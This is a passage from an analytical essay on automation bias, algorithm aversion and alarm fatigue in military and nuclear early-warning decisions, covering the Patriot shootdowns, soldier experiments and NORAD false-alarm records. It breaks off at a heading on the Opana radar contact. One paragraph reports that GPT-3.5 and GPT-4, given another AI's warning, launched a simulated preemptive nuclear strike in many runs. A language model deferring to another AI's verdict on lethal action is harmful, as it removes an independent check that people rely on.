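Radiologists have shown the same pattern with suggestions they believed came from AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

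| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of the wrongly labeled mammograms wrong. Ten correct suggestions had been enough to win these doctors' trust. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI, so the results show how people respond to advice they think comes from an AI and may not carry over to a tool in daily use.

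Language models can have a similar effect. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized study in which physicians using an advanced model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses, even when the model was wrong. According to the clinical reasoning review, fluent, confident text plausibly makes the bias worse, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

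### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Military crews have made lethal decisions based on a computer's wrong classification. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires interceptors at missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify what the radar detects and, according to MIT Technology Review, show operators the results as icons on a screen.

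On 22 March, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar tracked a British Tornado descending toward its base. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) query, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and fired in self-defense, killing both men in the Tornado.

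The Tornado's IFF had failed. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it had probably lost power, and that it had seemed to the airmen to be working normally. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also so wide that an ordinary aircraft could fit it. Caplin (2004), a British defense minister reporting the inquiry's findings to Parliament, listed both as contributory factors, along with rules of engagement that did too little to protect friendly aircraft.

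In the other shootdown, a battery fired at a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

The crews had learned to act quickly on what the screen showed. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That would make sense in a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days of war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,500 for every missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

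According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) add in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Army guidance made automatic engagement the default and that critics faulted the training for relying on rote drills. They also think Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. But in that war a software problem stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud missile that killed 28 Americans, according to a government investigation quoted in The Register (2004).

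Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdowns as automation bias, and note that in some of them a person had to confirm the engagement and did so on a wrongly identified track. The case for individual bias is fairly weak for the crew that shot down the Tornado. They made a check that agreed with the computer, and US Central Command found that they had followed existing procedures, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. To hold fire, they would have had to go against their training while a missile appeared to be heading for them.

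Most of the excessive trust was in the procedure, which treated an aircraft's silence as strong evidence that it was a missile. The Defense Science Board found that identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very poorly in the war, as in many earlier exercises. Suppose friendly aircraft failed to answer one query in 20 (an invented figure) and missiles never answered. Silence would then multiply the odds of a missile by 20. With 4,500 friendly flights for every missile, an object that did not answer would still be about 225 times more likely to be friendly, before considering its speed and path.

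The board recommended giving operators more control, but that has risks too. Kahn and colleagues write that the US Navy taught crews of its similar Aegis system to rely more on their own judgment. In 1988 an Aegis ship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, already fighting Iranian vessels, reported a military aircraft descending.

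The Patriot crews resembled a nuclear warning crew much more than students at a simulator do, because they faced what looked like a real missile and had very little time. But they were protecting themselves in a war that had already begun, and their mistake could not start a nuclear war. They also had less help. NORAD's staff can call the sensor sites, while the Defense Science Board found that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own headquarters.

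## Experiments with soldiers and simulated nuclear crises

The Patriot inquiries could not fully separate what the crews believed from what their procedures required. Experiments can separate the two more clearly. Since 2022, several research teams have given soldiers, officer cadets or members of the public advice from an AI, or from something they believed was an AI. The results conflict. In one study, nearly a third of participants launched a simulated nuclear strike based on a machine's unsupported warning. In another, soldiers trusted a human intelligence officer more than an AI. None of the participants worked on a nuclear warning crew, and their decisions had no real consequences.

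### Who follows wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) is by far the largest study, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Each participant saw ten military aircraft and had either ten or seven seconds to classify each one as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The teammate was either an AI or a human analyst, and the instructions described it as either extensively tested or still in testing.

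The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, based on their knowledge, familiarity and experience using it. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after the AI's advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a middling background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to beginners' overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may trust it without knowing its limits.

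The curve shows how much the AI influenced people, but not how often it misled them, because it combines switches made after right and wrong advice. Switching was often sensible. Participants had classified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so an extensively tested algorithm must have seemed more reliable than their own judgment. Among the participants who did worst in practice, those with little AI background corrected a mistake in about half of their switches and created one in the other half. With more background, the share that corrected a mistake rose to nearly 70%.

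Whether participants were swayed more by a human or an AI depended on how the teammate was described. A human analyst led them to change more answers than an AI did when both were described as extensively tested, but the AI had more influence when the teammate was described as still in testing.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

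| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second and fourth rows both describe commission errors, but they have different denominators. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The estimates in the last row come from a regression that used only the rounds with wrong advice, which roughly doubles both rates. The regression also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI, and attitudes to AI. The higher figures are more useful for nuclear warning because they give the chance that a person accepts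 a machine's advice when it is wrong.

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may be the reason, since all cadets learn about working with AI. In support of this, cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the teammate as extensively tested, while testing made little difference to the matched civilians. The cadets also hardly distinguished between AI and human teammates, so they seem to have been judging how good the advice was likely to be.

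The evidence that training caused the difference is much weaker than the evidence that the difference exists. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right against 52% for the civilians, and five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill to adjust for. The cadets took the survey in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were all at an American academy, and fewer than half of those invited finished the survey. In the regression, background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. This counts somewhat against AI education as the explanation, although a linear term could miss the curved relationship that Horowitz and Kahn found.

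Participants could revise an answer only after a teammate had spoken, so the design could not test for omission errors, such as a cadet overlooking an attack that the machine had failed to report.

### When keeping one's own answer is not distrust

Kahn and colleagues labeled the third row of the table "algorithm aversion," but most of what it counts does not fit that label. The row's values are about the same for both groups. Taken at face value, the table suggests that people ignored good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice.

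The AI's advice was right in about half of the 1,592 civilian rounds, or roughly 800. The 718 rounds labeled as aversion are about 90% of those. It is hard to believe that people who were little better than guessing in practice rejected nine out of ten correct suggestions. Many must have already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. Others may have disagreed because they were confident in what they had seen, not because they particularly distrusted machines. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

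A better measure would count only the rounds in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. Without it, the near-identical 45% figures are very weak evidence of whether military training reduces distrust of AI. Distrust of a correct machine can be deadly, as when the crew of the *Vincennes* overrode a system that had identified the airliner correctly.

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment with a similar difficulty. In it, 81 officer cadets acted as remote gunners protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, and could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some of the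 labels were wrong.

The labels made no significant difference, whether right or wrong. The cadets needed help, since in one series of clips they were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera instead of a rifle. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, so they may have ignored the labels altogether. They could also see for themselves what the stranger was holding. With only 81 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it is weak evidence that such labels have no influence.

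### Soldiers who trusted the officer more

The strongest evidence of reluctance to follow a military AI comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. Its abstract, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier reprinted in *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a close replica of a real AI system that helps choose targets. Participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

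*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants in that study were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Giving participants more detailed information about the target eliminated this gap, though researchers disagree about how much explanations help in other settings. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

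The sample is large and made up of people with military experience, so this is much better evidence about soldiers than a survey of the public. But a lower approval rate for the AI does not by itself show a mistake. If a recommendation to strike was poor, the people who made a mistake were those who approved it on an officer's word. Algorithm aversion, in the strict sense, means rejecting an algorithm's advice when it deserved acceptance.

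The finding on automation bias shows only that participants did not defer to the AI more than to officers. They could still have deferred too much to both. To find out, researchers would need to know how often participants approved strikes that the available evidence did not support.

In the war in Gaza, by contrast, investigative journalists reported that human checks of AI-assisted targets lasted less than a minute, according to *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* from RUSI, a British defense research institute. RUSI thinks the likely reasons were a mixture of automation bias, pressure to produce targets and tired analysts. The Israeli military said its systems only help manage intelligence. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the military's use of one system, Lavender, reflected how much uncertainty commanders had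 agreed to accept.

If the reports are right, the experiment's results could still be consistent with what happened in the war, because a soldier answering a survey has no quota and has not already reviewed dozens of targets that day. Commanders may also have wanted fast approval, in which case an individual's trust in the machine would matter less, as it did with Patriot.

### An unsupported warning of nuclear attack

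Of these studies, the experiment in Tao's *AI-nuclear integration*, done for an undergraduate thesis, comes closest to a nuclear decision. In it, 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 early-warning indicators, and participants had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

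One group had only the indicators. The other two also saw risk assessments that Tao had written but that participants believed came from a language model trained on military data. The AI was reliable in all four early crises for one of these groups, but for the other it failed once by rating the risk of a clearly quiet situation far too high.

In the fifth crisis, the indicators again looked fairly harmless, but the AI estimated a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a preemptive strike.

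| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |
| No AI | 8.8% |

The reliable AI more than tripled the launch rate and raised participants' own estimates of the danger. Its assessment used only the 25 indicators that participants also saw. They could reasonably have thought that it interpreted the indicators better than they did, but four correct assessments are weak evidence of that. A system that is right only 80% of the time would get four in a row right about 41% of the time.

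The participants who launched may also have required relatively little certainty to do so. Across all the crises, Tao found that participants tended to choose a strike once they put the chance of an enemy launch above about 61%. Under the threshold rule, this implies that they considered a wrongful strike only about 1.6 times as harmful as wrongly waiting. Anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67% was therefore above the threshold for launching. A president who considered a wrongful strike ten times as harmful as wrongly waiting could fully accept the AI's estimate and still not launch.

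The groups were small. The percentages and the total of 113 imply groups of 35, 44 and 34 people, so the main result compares 11 launches with the reliable AI to three with no AI. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 5 to 41 percentage points. The reliable AI probably increased launches, but the estimate of a threefold increase is very uncertain. The experiment also used only one test crisis, and 68% of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise.

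The most serious gap is that nobody received the same warning from a human adviser. If an expert with four correct assessments had said 67% and urged a strike, just as many people might have launched. The experiment would then show that people follow advisers with a good record, whether human or machine. Tao acknowledges this. The Israeli results make it a real possibility, because soldiers there were more willing to approve a strike on a human's advice than on a machine's.

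The decision also differs from launch under attack. Participants were considering a strike before any missile had been launched, and that strike might have prevented the attack by destroying the enemy's missiles. Waiting may therefore have seemed more harmful to them than it should seem to a president who learns of an attack only once the missiles are in flight.

Tao does not claim to know whether the effect would be larger or smaller in a real crisis. A leader might try much harder to check a warning when millions of lives depended on it, and might be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But real operators could have years of good experience with a system instead of four rounds, and the system might analyze thousands of indicators that they had no time to read.

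Tao also ran the experiment on two language models, now several generations old, ten times per condition. Neither model launched in the fifth crisis without the AI's warning. With the reliable AI's warning, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Newer models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to count a second AI as an independent check if it is given the first one's verdict.

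### Letting people see the machine fail

The group that had seen the AI fail launched about as rarely as the group with no AI, even though the warning in the fifth crisis was identical. Tao recommends showing operators simulated failures during training. This looks more promising than a verbal warning, since Skitka's students followed most of their aid's wrong instructions despite receiving one.

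However, Tao tested only what happened when the AI was wrong, with no round in which it was right but the indicators looked quiet. Participants who had seen it fail might have dismissed a correct warning just as readily. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a system more after a failure, even when it was normally very reliable. Training of this kind could replace automation bias with algorithm aversion. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

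The AI's record in that group was also poor enough to justify ignoring it, since it had been badly wrong in one crisis out of four. A real warning system would fail far less often. If instructors showed failures at a realistic rate, a crew might see a great many correct reports before the first failure. If they showed failures much more often, the crew would learn to think the system is less reliable than it is. The experiment also measured the failure's effect only a few minutes after it happened, and nobody has tested whether that effect would last through months of uneventful shifts.

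### Why the results conflict

All the stakes in these experiments were imaginary, but the scenarios differed in what participants were deciding and what they could check.

| Experiment | What a mistake would mean | Time limit | Did the advice urge action? | Could participants check it? | Influence of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | Misidentifying an aircraft | 7 or 10 seconds | No, it only named the aircraft's side | Yes, in the easier rounds | Cadets followed about 8% of wrong advice, civilians 18% |
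| *Black Box Warfare* | Killing civilians, or losing a target | None described | Yes, a strike | Better with the added details | Less than a human officer's |
| Tao | Starting a nuclear war, or suffering a first strike | 105 seconds | Yes, a preemptive strike | Yes, against 25 indicators | Launches rose from 8.8% to 31.4% |
| Dobos and colleagues | Shooting a civilian, or letting an attacker shoot | About 20 seconds | No, labels only named objects | Yes, on the video | None detected |

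The Israeli and nuclear experiments may conflict largely because they compared the AI with different alternatives. Tao compared advice from an AI with no advice, while the Israeli team compared it with advice from a human. The same people could produce both results if they would follow an AI when they had no other advice and follow an officer even more readily.

Both experiments involved lethal decisions and advice to attack, so high stakes alone do not explain the difference. But refusing the advice had different consequences. A soldier who turned down a strike lost a target, while a participant who ignored the AI in Tao's experiment risked a nuclear attack on the United States. Skitka's students also leaned further toward acting when inaction could release radiation. If the consequences of refusing explain the difference, deference would be more likely in a nuclear crisis than in ordinary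 targeting, but no experiment has varied those consequences while keeping everything else the same.

Time pressure does not explain the differences in the results either, since the strongest effect of an AI came with the longest time limit. The best test of time pressure is within Horowitz and Kahn's study, where the rate of switching after AI advice was about 3.5 percentage points higher in harder rounds. Those rounds combined time limits with more heavily hidden aircraft, so the difficulty of seeing the aircraft may have contributed more to the increase than the time limits did. The increase was about the same after human advice, which suggests that people under strain rely more on any adviser.

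People's existing beliefs may matter too. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop at the European Leadership Network, a security think tank. Groups that included military advisers and behavioral scientists played through the same nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added deepfakes, cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation, and the third kept these and added warnings about bias.

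Participants said that they welcomed the AI's output when it fitted their group's view and tended to set it aside when it did not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one of them said. They also thought that people who were unsure of themselves might rely on it heavily. The report contains only participants' reflections and no measured rates, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiments. The comment about unsure people is consistent with Horowitz and Kahn, whose participants changed their answers more often after AI advice if they had done badly in practice. The claim that people set aside output they disagree with fits Tao's result less well, because in that experiment the AI contradicted the indicators and almost a third of the group still launched.

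In three of the four experiments, participants could see the raw evidence whenever the AI advised them, at least in the rounds that counted, whereas a president would have only an officer's briefing. If leaders resemble the Israeli soldiers, they would be warier of a machine's assessment than of a general's. But that wariness could disappear if a general passed on the machine's assessment, particularly if the president did not know it came from a machine.

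## Alarm fatigue in strategic warning

Participants in those experiments saw a handful of warnings in one sitting, whereas a missile warning crew sees thousands over the years, none of which has so far been a nuclear attack. In what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, people stop believing a warning because earlier ones were false. Alarm fatigue is a broader term for a slower or weaker response to alarms after many that needed no action, even if the person still believes them.

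The standard example of alarm fatigue is the hospital ward, where bedside monitors sound all day and many of the alarms require no action. A monitor may correctly detect that a patient's heart rate has crossed a limit for a few seconds, even though the nurse doesn't need to respond. Missile warning systems produce the same kind of alarm. When a satellite correctly detects a foreign rocket test, its crew has to check a launch that is not an attack.

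### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two ways of depending on a warning system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. For example, a cockpit light might warn of ice in the carburetor, which can stop the engine. A pilot who turns on the carburetor heat when the light comes on is complying, while one who never checks for ice when the light is off is relying on it.

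*Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014) found that false alarms affected both compliance and reliance, while misses affected only reliance. People who had learned that the alerts were often wrong changed both how they responded to an alert and how careful they were when there was none. The simplest prediction, that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, does not account for the effect of false alarms on reliance.

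Too much compliance with alarms leads to commission errors, and too much reliance on their absence leads to omission errors. Missile warning crews have had many false alarms, which reduce compliance. But they have never seen the system miss an attack, because no attack has happened. The closest equivalent would be a test launch that intelligence had predicted but the sensors missed. So crews have much more reason to doubt an alarm than a blank screen.

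### Cancelled threats and ignored alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran some of the first experiments on false alarms, which he published in a 1984 book. He warned volunteers of a threat, gave them a pedal to press for protection, and then cancelled the threat. After false alarms, fewer of them pressed the pedal, and those who did pressed it fewer times and more slowly. Compliance fell further with each consecutive false alarm but rose sharply after a true one. A nuclear warning crew can't regain trust in its alarms that way, because the first true alarm would be the attack.

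In 1995 James Bliss and colleagues found that most people match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true. If a quarter of the alarms are true, they answer about a quarter of all alarms. This is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes the true alarms from the false ones. Someone who answers a quarter at random catches only a quarter of the real emergencies and treats 62.5% of alarms correctly (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Ignoring every alarm would be correct 75% of the time, and answering every alarm would catch every emergency. One of these two strategies is always at least as good as matching, however serious each kind of error is.

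A crew that matched in this way would ignore almost every missile warning. But a crew can also check an alarm before deciding, so the comparison with these experiments is fairly loose.

Ignoring alarms can also have benefits. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), student pilots did a simulated flying task while an alert warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. As false alarms increased, the pilots complied with the alert less and flew better, presumably because they gave it less attention.

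### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

The cry-wolf effect is much less certain among professionals. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts from real operations warning that two aircraft were getting too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more of the true ones or react to them later, contrary to what the behavior of Breznitz's volunteers would suggest. Nor did aircraft come too close more often there. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

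That last finding probably explains the others. Controllers watch the aircraft on radar all the time, so an alert mostly repeats what they already know, and they can quickly see whether it is right. More than half of the alerts were also true. A missile warning crew, however, can't watch an attack develop before the sensors report one, and no alarm has yet turned out to be an attack. The study also compared facilities that may have differed in other ways, such as traffic or staffing.

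Other estimates of unneeded alerts are higher. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that, for flights between airports, 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. They based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so the figures are hard to use as evidence about alarm fatigue. A true alert that a controller ignored because of fatigue could be counted as a nuisance.

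The most extreme case comes from West Africa, where experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from 11 months of high-altitude traffic. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that they judged 313 of the alerts (99.4%) false. At that rate, a controller who ignored every alert would almost always be right. The paper also warns that when false alerts share a sound with other alarms, controllers might start disregarding accurate alarms too. It predicts this cry-wolf effect but did not observe it, because it measured the alerts rather than controllers' responses to them.

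### How many alarms American crews handled

Congress and NORAD released counts of the telephone conferences in which officers discussed missile warnings. Marsh collected NORAD's figures for seven years:

| Year | Routine Missile Display Conferences | Missile Display Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
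| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
| **Total** | **17,796** | **999** | **6** |

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) gives the same figures for 1979. It also lists 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats in the first half of 1980, which is consistent with the total for that year.

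The first column counts routine conferences, the least alarming kind. Staff held them when a sensor picked up something that was neither threatening nor ambiguous, or when engineers moved or adjusted a sensor in a way that might produce odd data. By 1983 there were about nine a day. Critics in the 1980s spoke of more than 20,000 false indications of missile attack between 1977 and 1984, a total that appears to consist of these conferences. Marsh rightly leaves them out of her count of false alarms, because in most of them nobody had reason to think an attack was under way.

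The second column covers detections that might have threatened North America, about five a week by 1983. The duty officer at any of the four command posts could call a conference. After checks with the sensor sites, NORAD's commander ended the conference by declaring whether there was a threat. Marsh estimated that this took about two minutes if the information agreed.

A Threat Assessment Conference brought in senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began precautions, such as preparing bombers to take off so that an attack would not destroy them on the ground. Only six of the 999 possible threats (0.6%) seem to have reached this level.

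Marsh attributes the sixfold rise in possible threats to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference, so the rise does not mean that the equipment was getting worse. The counts are also a poor measure of computer faults. NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that equipment might send out false data two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of this before June 1980. In 1985, Bowsher, the head of Congress's audit agency, testified that false events had still not stopped (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

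Even the six serious alarms were of different kinds. Hart and Goldwater's list disproves Marsh's claim that the sensor sites saw no sign of a launch in any of them. Two of the four in 1979 and 1980 came from a training tape and a faulty chip. The other two began with real objects. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, a memo to the national security adviser, noted that launches from there were not unusual. This one went to a higher level because the area one missile might reach included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A call to the sensor site would have exposed the tape and the chip, but in the other two cases it would have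 confirmed that the radar and satellites had detected something.

### Routine is not the same as fatigue

A crew can handle its thousandth alarm as carefully as its first, so a record of 999 possible threats and no attacks does not prove that crews grew tired of alarms. Showing fatigue would require evidence that responses became slower or weaker as alarms accumulated, and the public counts include no response times.

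Frequent alarms also give crews practice. Blair (2007) writes in *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status* that crews carry out a three-minute assessment almost every day, and sometimes more than once a day. The triggers include satellite launches, rockets fired in regional wars, aircraft using afterburners and wildfires. Lieutenant-General St-Amand, a Canadian officer at NORAD, told a parliamentary committee that his staff assess ballistic missile launches "every single day" (openparliament.ca).

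Blair describes these drills as a rush of adrenaline and checklists, often with some confusion. Drills like that are not boring, though working through a checklist by rote can also be a kind of inattention.

Routine detections may teach warning crews to expect an innocent explanation. In Stars and Stripes' *Atop the world*, a member of the radar staff at Thule in Greenland said that, to his knowledge, they had never detected anything unexpected, because intelligence agencies told them about tests in advance. According to the article, tracking objects in space makes up 98% of the staff's work. A surprise attack would be their first detection without an innocent explanation, and they might spend some time looking for one.

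People further up the chain hear too few alarms to get used to them. William Odom, then a colonel and the national security adviser's military assistant, took the Pentagon's call about the supposed missile off Oregon at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Crews filter out nearly all alarms before they reach anyone like him, so a warning that gets through seems more believable. Alarm fatigue would therefore do very little to make a president doubt a false warning, even though it might cause a crew to dismiss a real attack.

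Organizations can also become used to false alarms. After the training tape incident, State Department adviser Marshall Shulman worried that officials had come to treat false alerts as normal, writing of a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me" (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012). Later events only partly support his concern. The government spent more than $16 million on fixes, including a separate test facility, but the new warning computers it had promised for 1987 had slipped to 1992 at the earliest, according to Bowsher.

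### Does a history of false alarms make crews safer?

False alarms are arguably good training for nuclear crews, because they teach people not to panic at a screen. The lesson is sound in peacetime, because a crew that expects most alarms to be false is less likely to report with high confidence that a fault is a real attack.

Doubting every alarm does not help a crew tell true alarms from false ones. In the earlier invented example, ten million days produced 99 true satellite alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If a weary crew dismisses half of them without looking, it passes on about 50 true alarms and 5,000 false ones. The share that are true is still about 1%, and the crew has missed half of the attacks. In signal detection theory, the crew has raised its threshold and left its sensitivity unchanged. Calling the sensor site increases sensitivity because it brings in new evidence.

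The day after the last false alarm of June 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored." Hart and Goldwater praised the crews for recognizing bad data. They also asked, but did not answer, whether the crews could have handled a real attack that began with bad data.

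False warnings are hard to identify because the signs of a fault can also appear in an attack. In June 1980, crews doubted the warning partly because different command posts were receiving different information. Five years later, Bowsher reported that the command posts' computers still processed data differently and could produce different assessments from the same input. Engineers had resolved only about half of the differences. A crew that had learned to treat disagreement between command posts as a sign of a fault might have dismissed a true warning.

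How much a delay matters depends on where the missile is launched. Blair writes, without citing a source, that in the two major American false alarms, crews took eight minutes instead of three to resolve the contradictions, and that their superiors immediately relieved them of duty both times. In an attack from Russian territory, taking eight minutes would matter little if leaders meant to wait for radar anyway. In a submarine attack with a 15-minute flight, the extra five minutes would use up all the time left for the president.

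Early warning also gives bombers time to take off and leaders time to reach safety, and both must begin within minutes. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert the bomber crews at any indication of attack. Afterwards, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors. The change reduced compliance with alarms through an official order rather than fatigue. The extra check seems worthwhile because it catches the most embarrassing faults and takes little time, but it might have delayed some bombers in a real attack.

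If Blair is right that whole crews were fired for slowness, those firings would have the opposite effect. An officer who knows that hesitating may end his career has a reason to settle on an answer quickly, whichever answer it is.

The skepticism may also disappear when leaders most need it. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, argues that officers would be less ready to dismiss a warning as a computer error in a period of great tension. This is partly reasonable because an attack is more likely in a crisis. But it means that years of peacetime false alarms may not prepare officers for a false alarm in a crisis, while the habit of looking for an innocent explanation could still slow the response to a surprise attack. Marsh wrote that operators might hesitate in that second case because an attack in peacetime is almost unimaginable, but neither Marsh's prediction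 nor Borning's has been tested.

### Graded alarms

A graded alarm is designed to avoid alarm fatigue by showing how strong the evidence is. Weak evidence might trigger an amber light and strong evidence a red one. People can then ignore most of the weak alarms without learning to ignore the strong ones.

Suppose the satellite system in the invented example used two grades of alarm, red and amber. Of its 99 true alarms, 95 are red and four are amber, and of its 10,000 false alarms, 100 are red and 9,900 are amber. About half of the red alarms are true, compared with 1% of all alarms. But only about one amber alarm in 2,500 is true, so crews will soon treat amber as meaningless and may miss the four attacks that trigger it.

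The American conferences were a graded alarm system run by people. They kept more than 99% of possible threats from reaching senior officers, and by 1983 nearly all the sorting took place at the lowest level. The system seems to have survived in some form, since the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyzed refers to National Event and National Threat conferences.

A warning's credibility grade is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. Marsh writes that a massive launch is easier to judge than a single missile because it strongly indicates a real attack. This is true of sensor detections, but the 1979 training tape and the 1980 faulty chip each put about 2,000 false missiles on a screen. Grading by the number of missiles would have rated two of the worst computer errors on record as the most credible warnings.

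Raising the level of a warning conference can also trigger military action. On 3 June 1980, the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference partly to end the alarm by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. Pacific Command's airborne command post took off anyway, because the higher conference level called for it.

Each step up also takes time. Marsh allowed about a minute for each of the three conferences if a missile was fired from land, but thought each might have to be cut to 30 seconds in a submarine attack. Crews also get far less practice at the upper levels. There were six Threat Assessment Conferences in seven years, compared with thousands of routine calls, so the people handling the most serious warnings would have almost no experience of doing so.

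## Disbelief of true warnings

People who receive a warning of a real attack may refuse to believe it. This has never happened with nuclear missiles, so the evidence comes from conventional surprise attacks. In most of those attacks, officers had hours or days rather than minutes to think about the signs, so the cases are only a rough guide to how people would respond to a missile alarm.

### The radar contact at Opana

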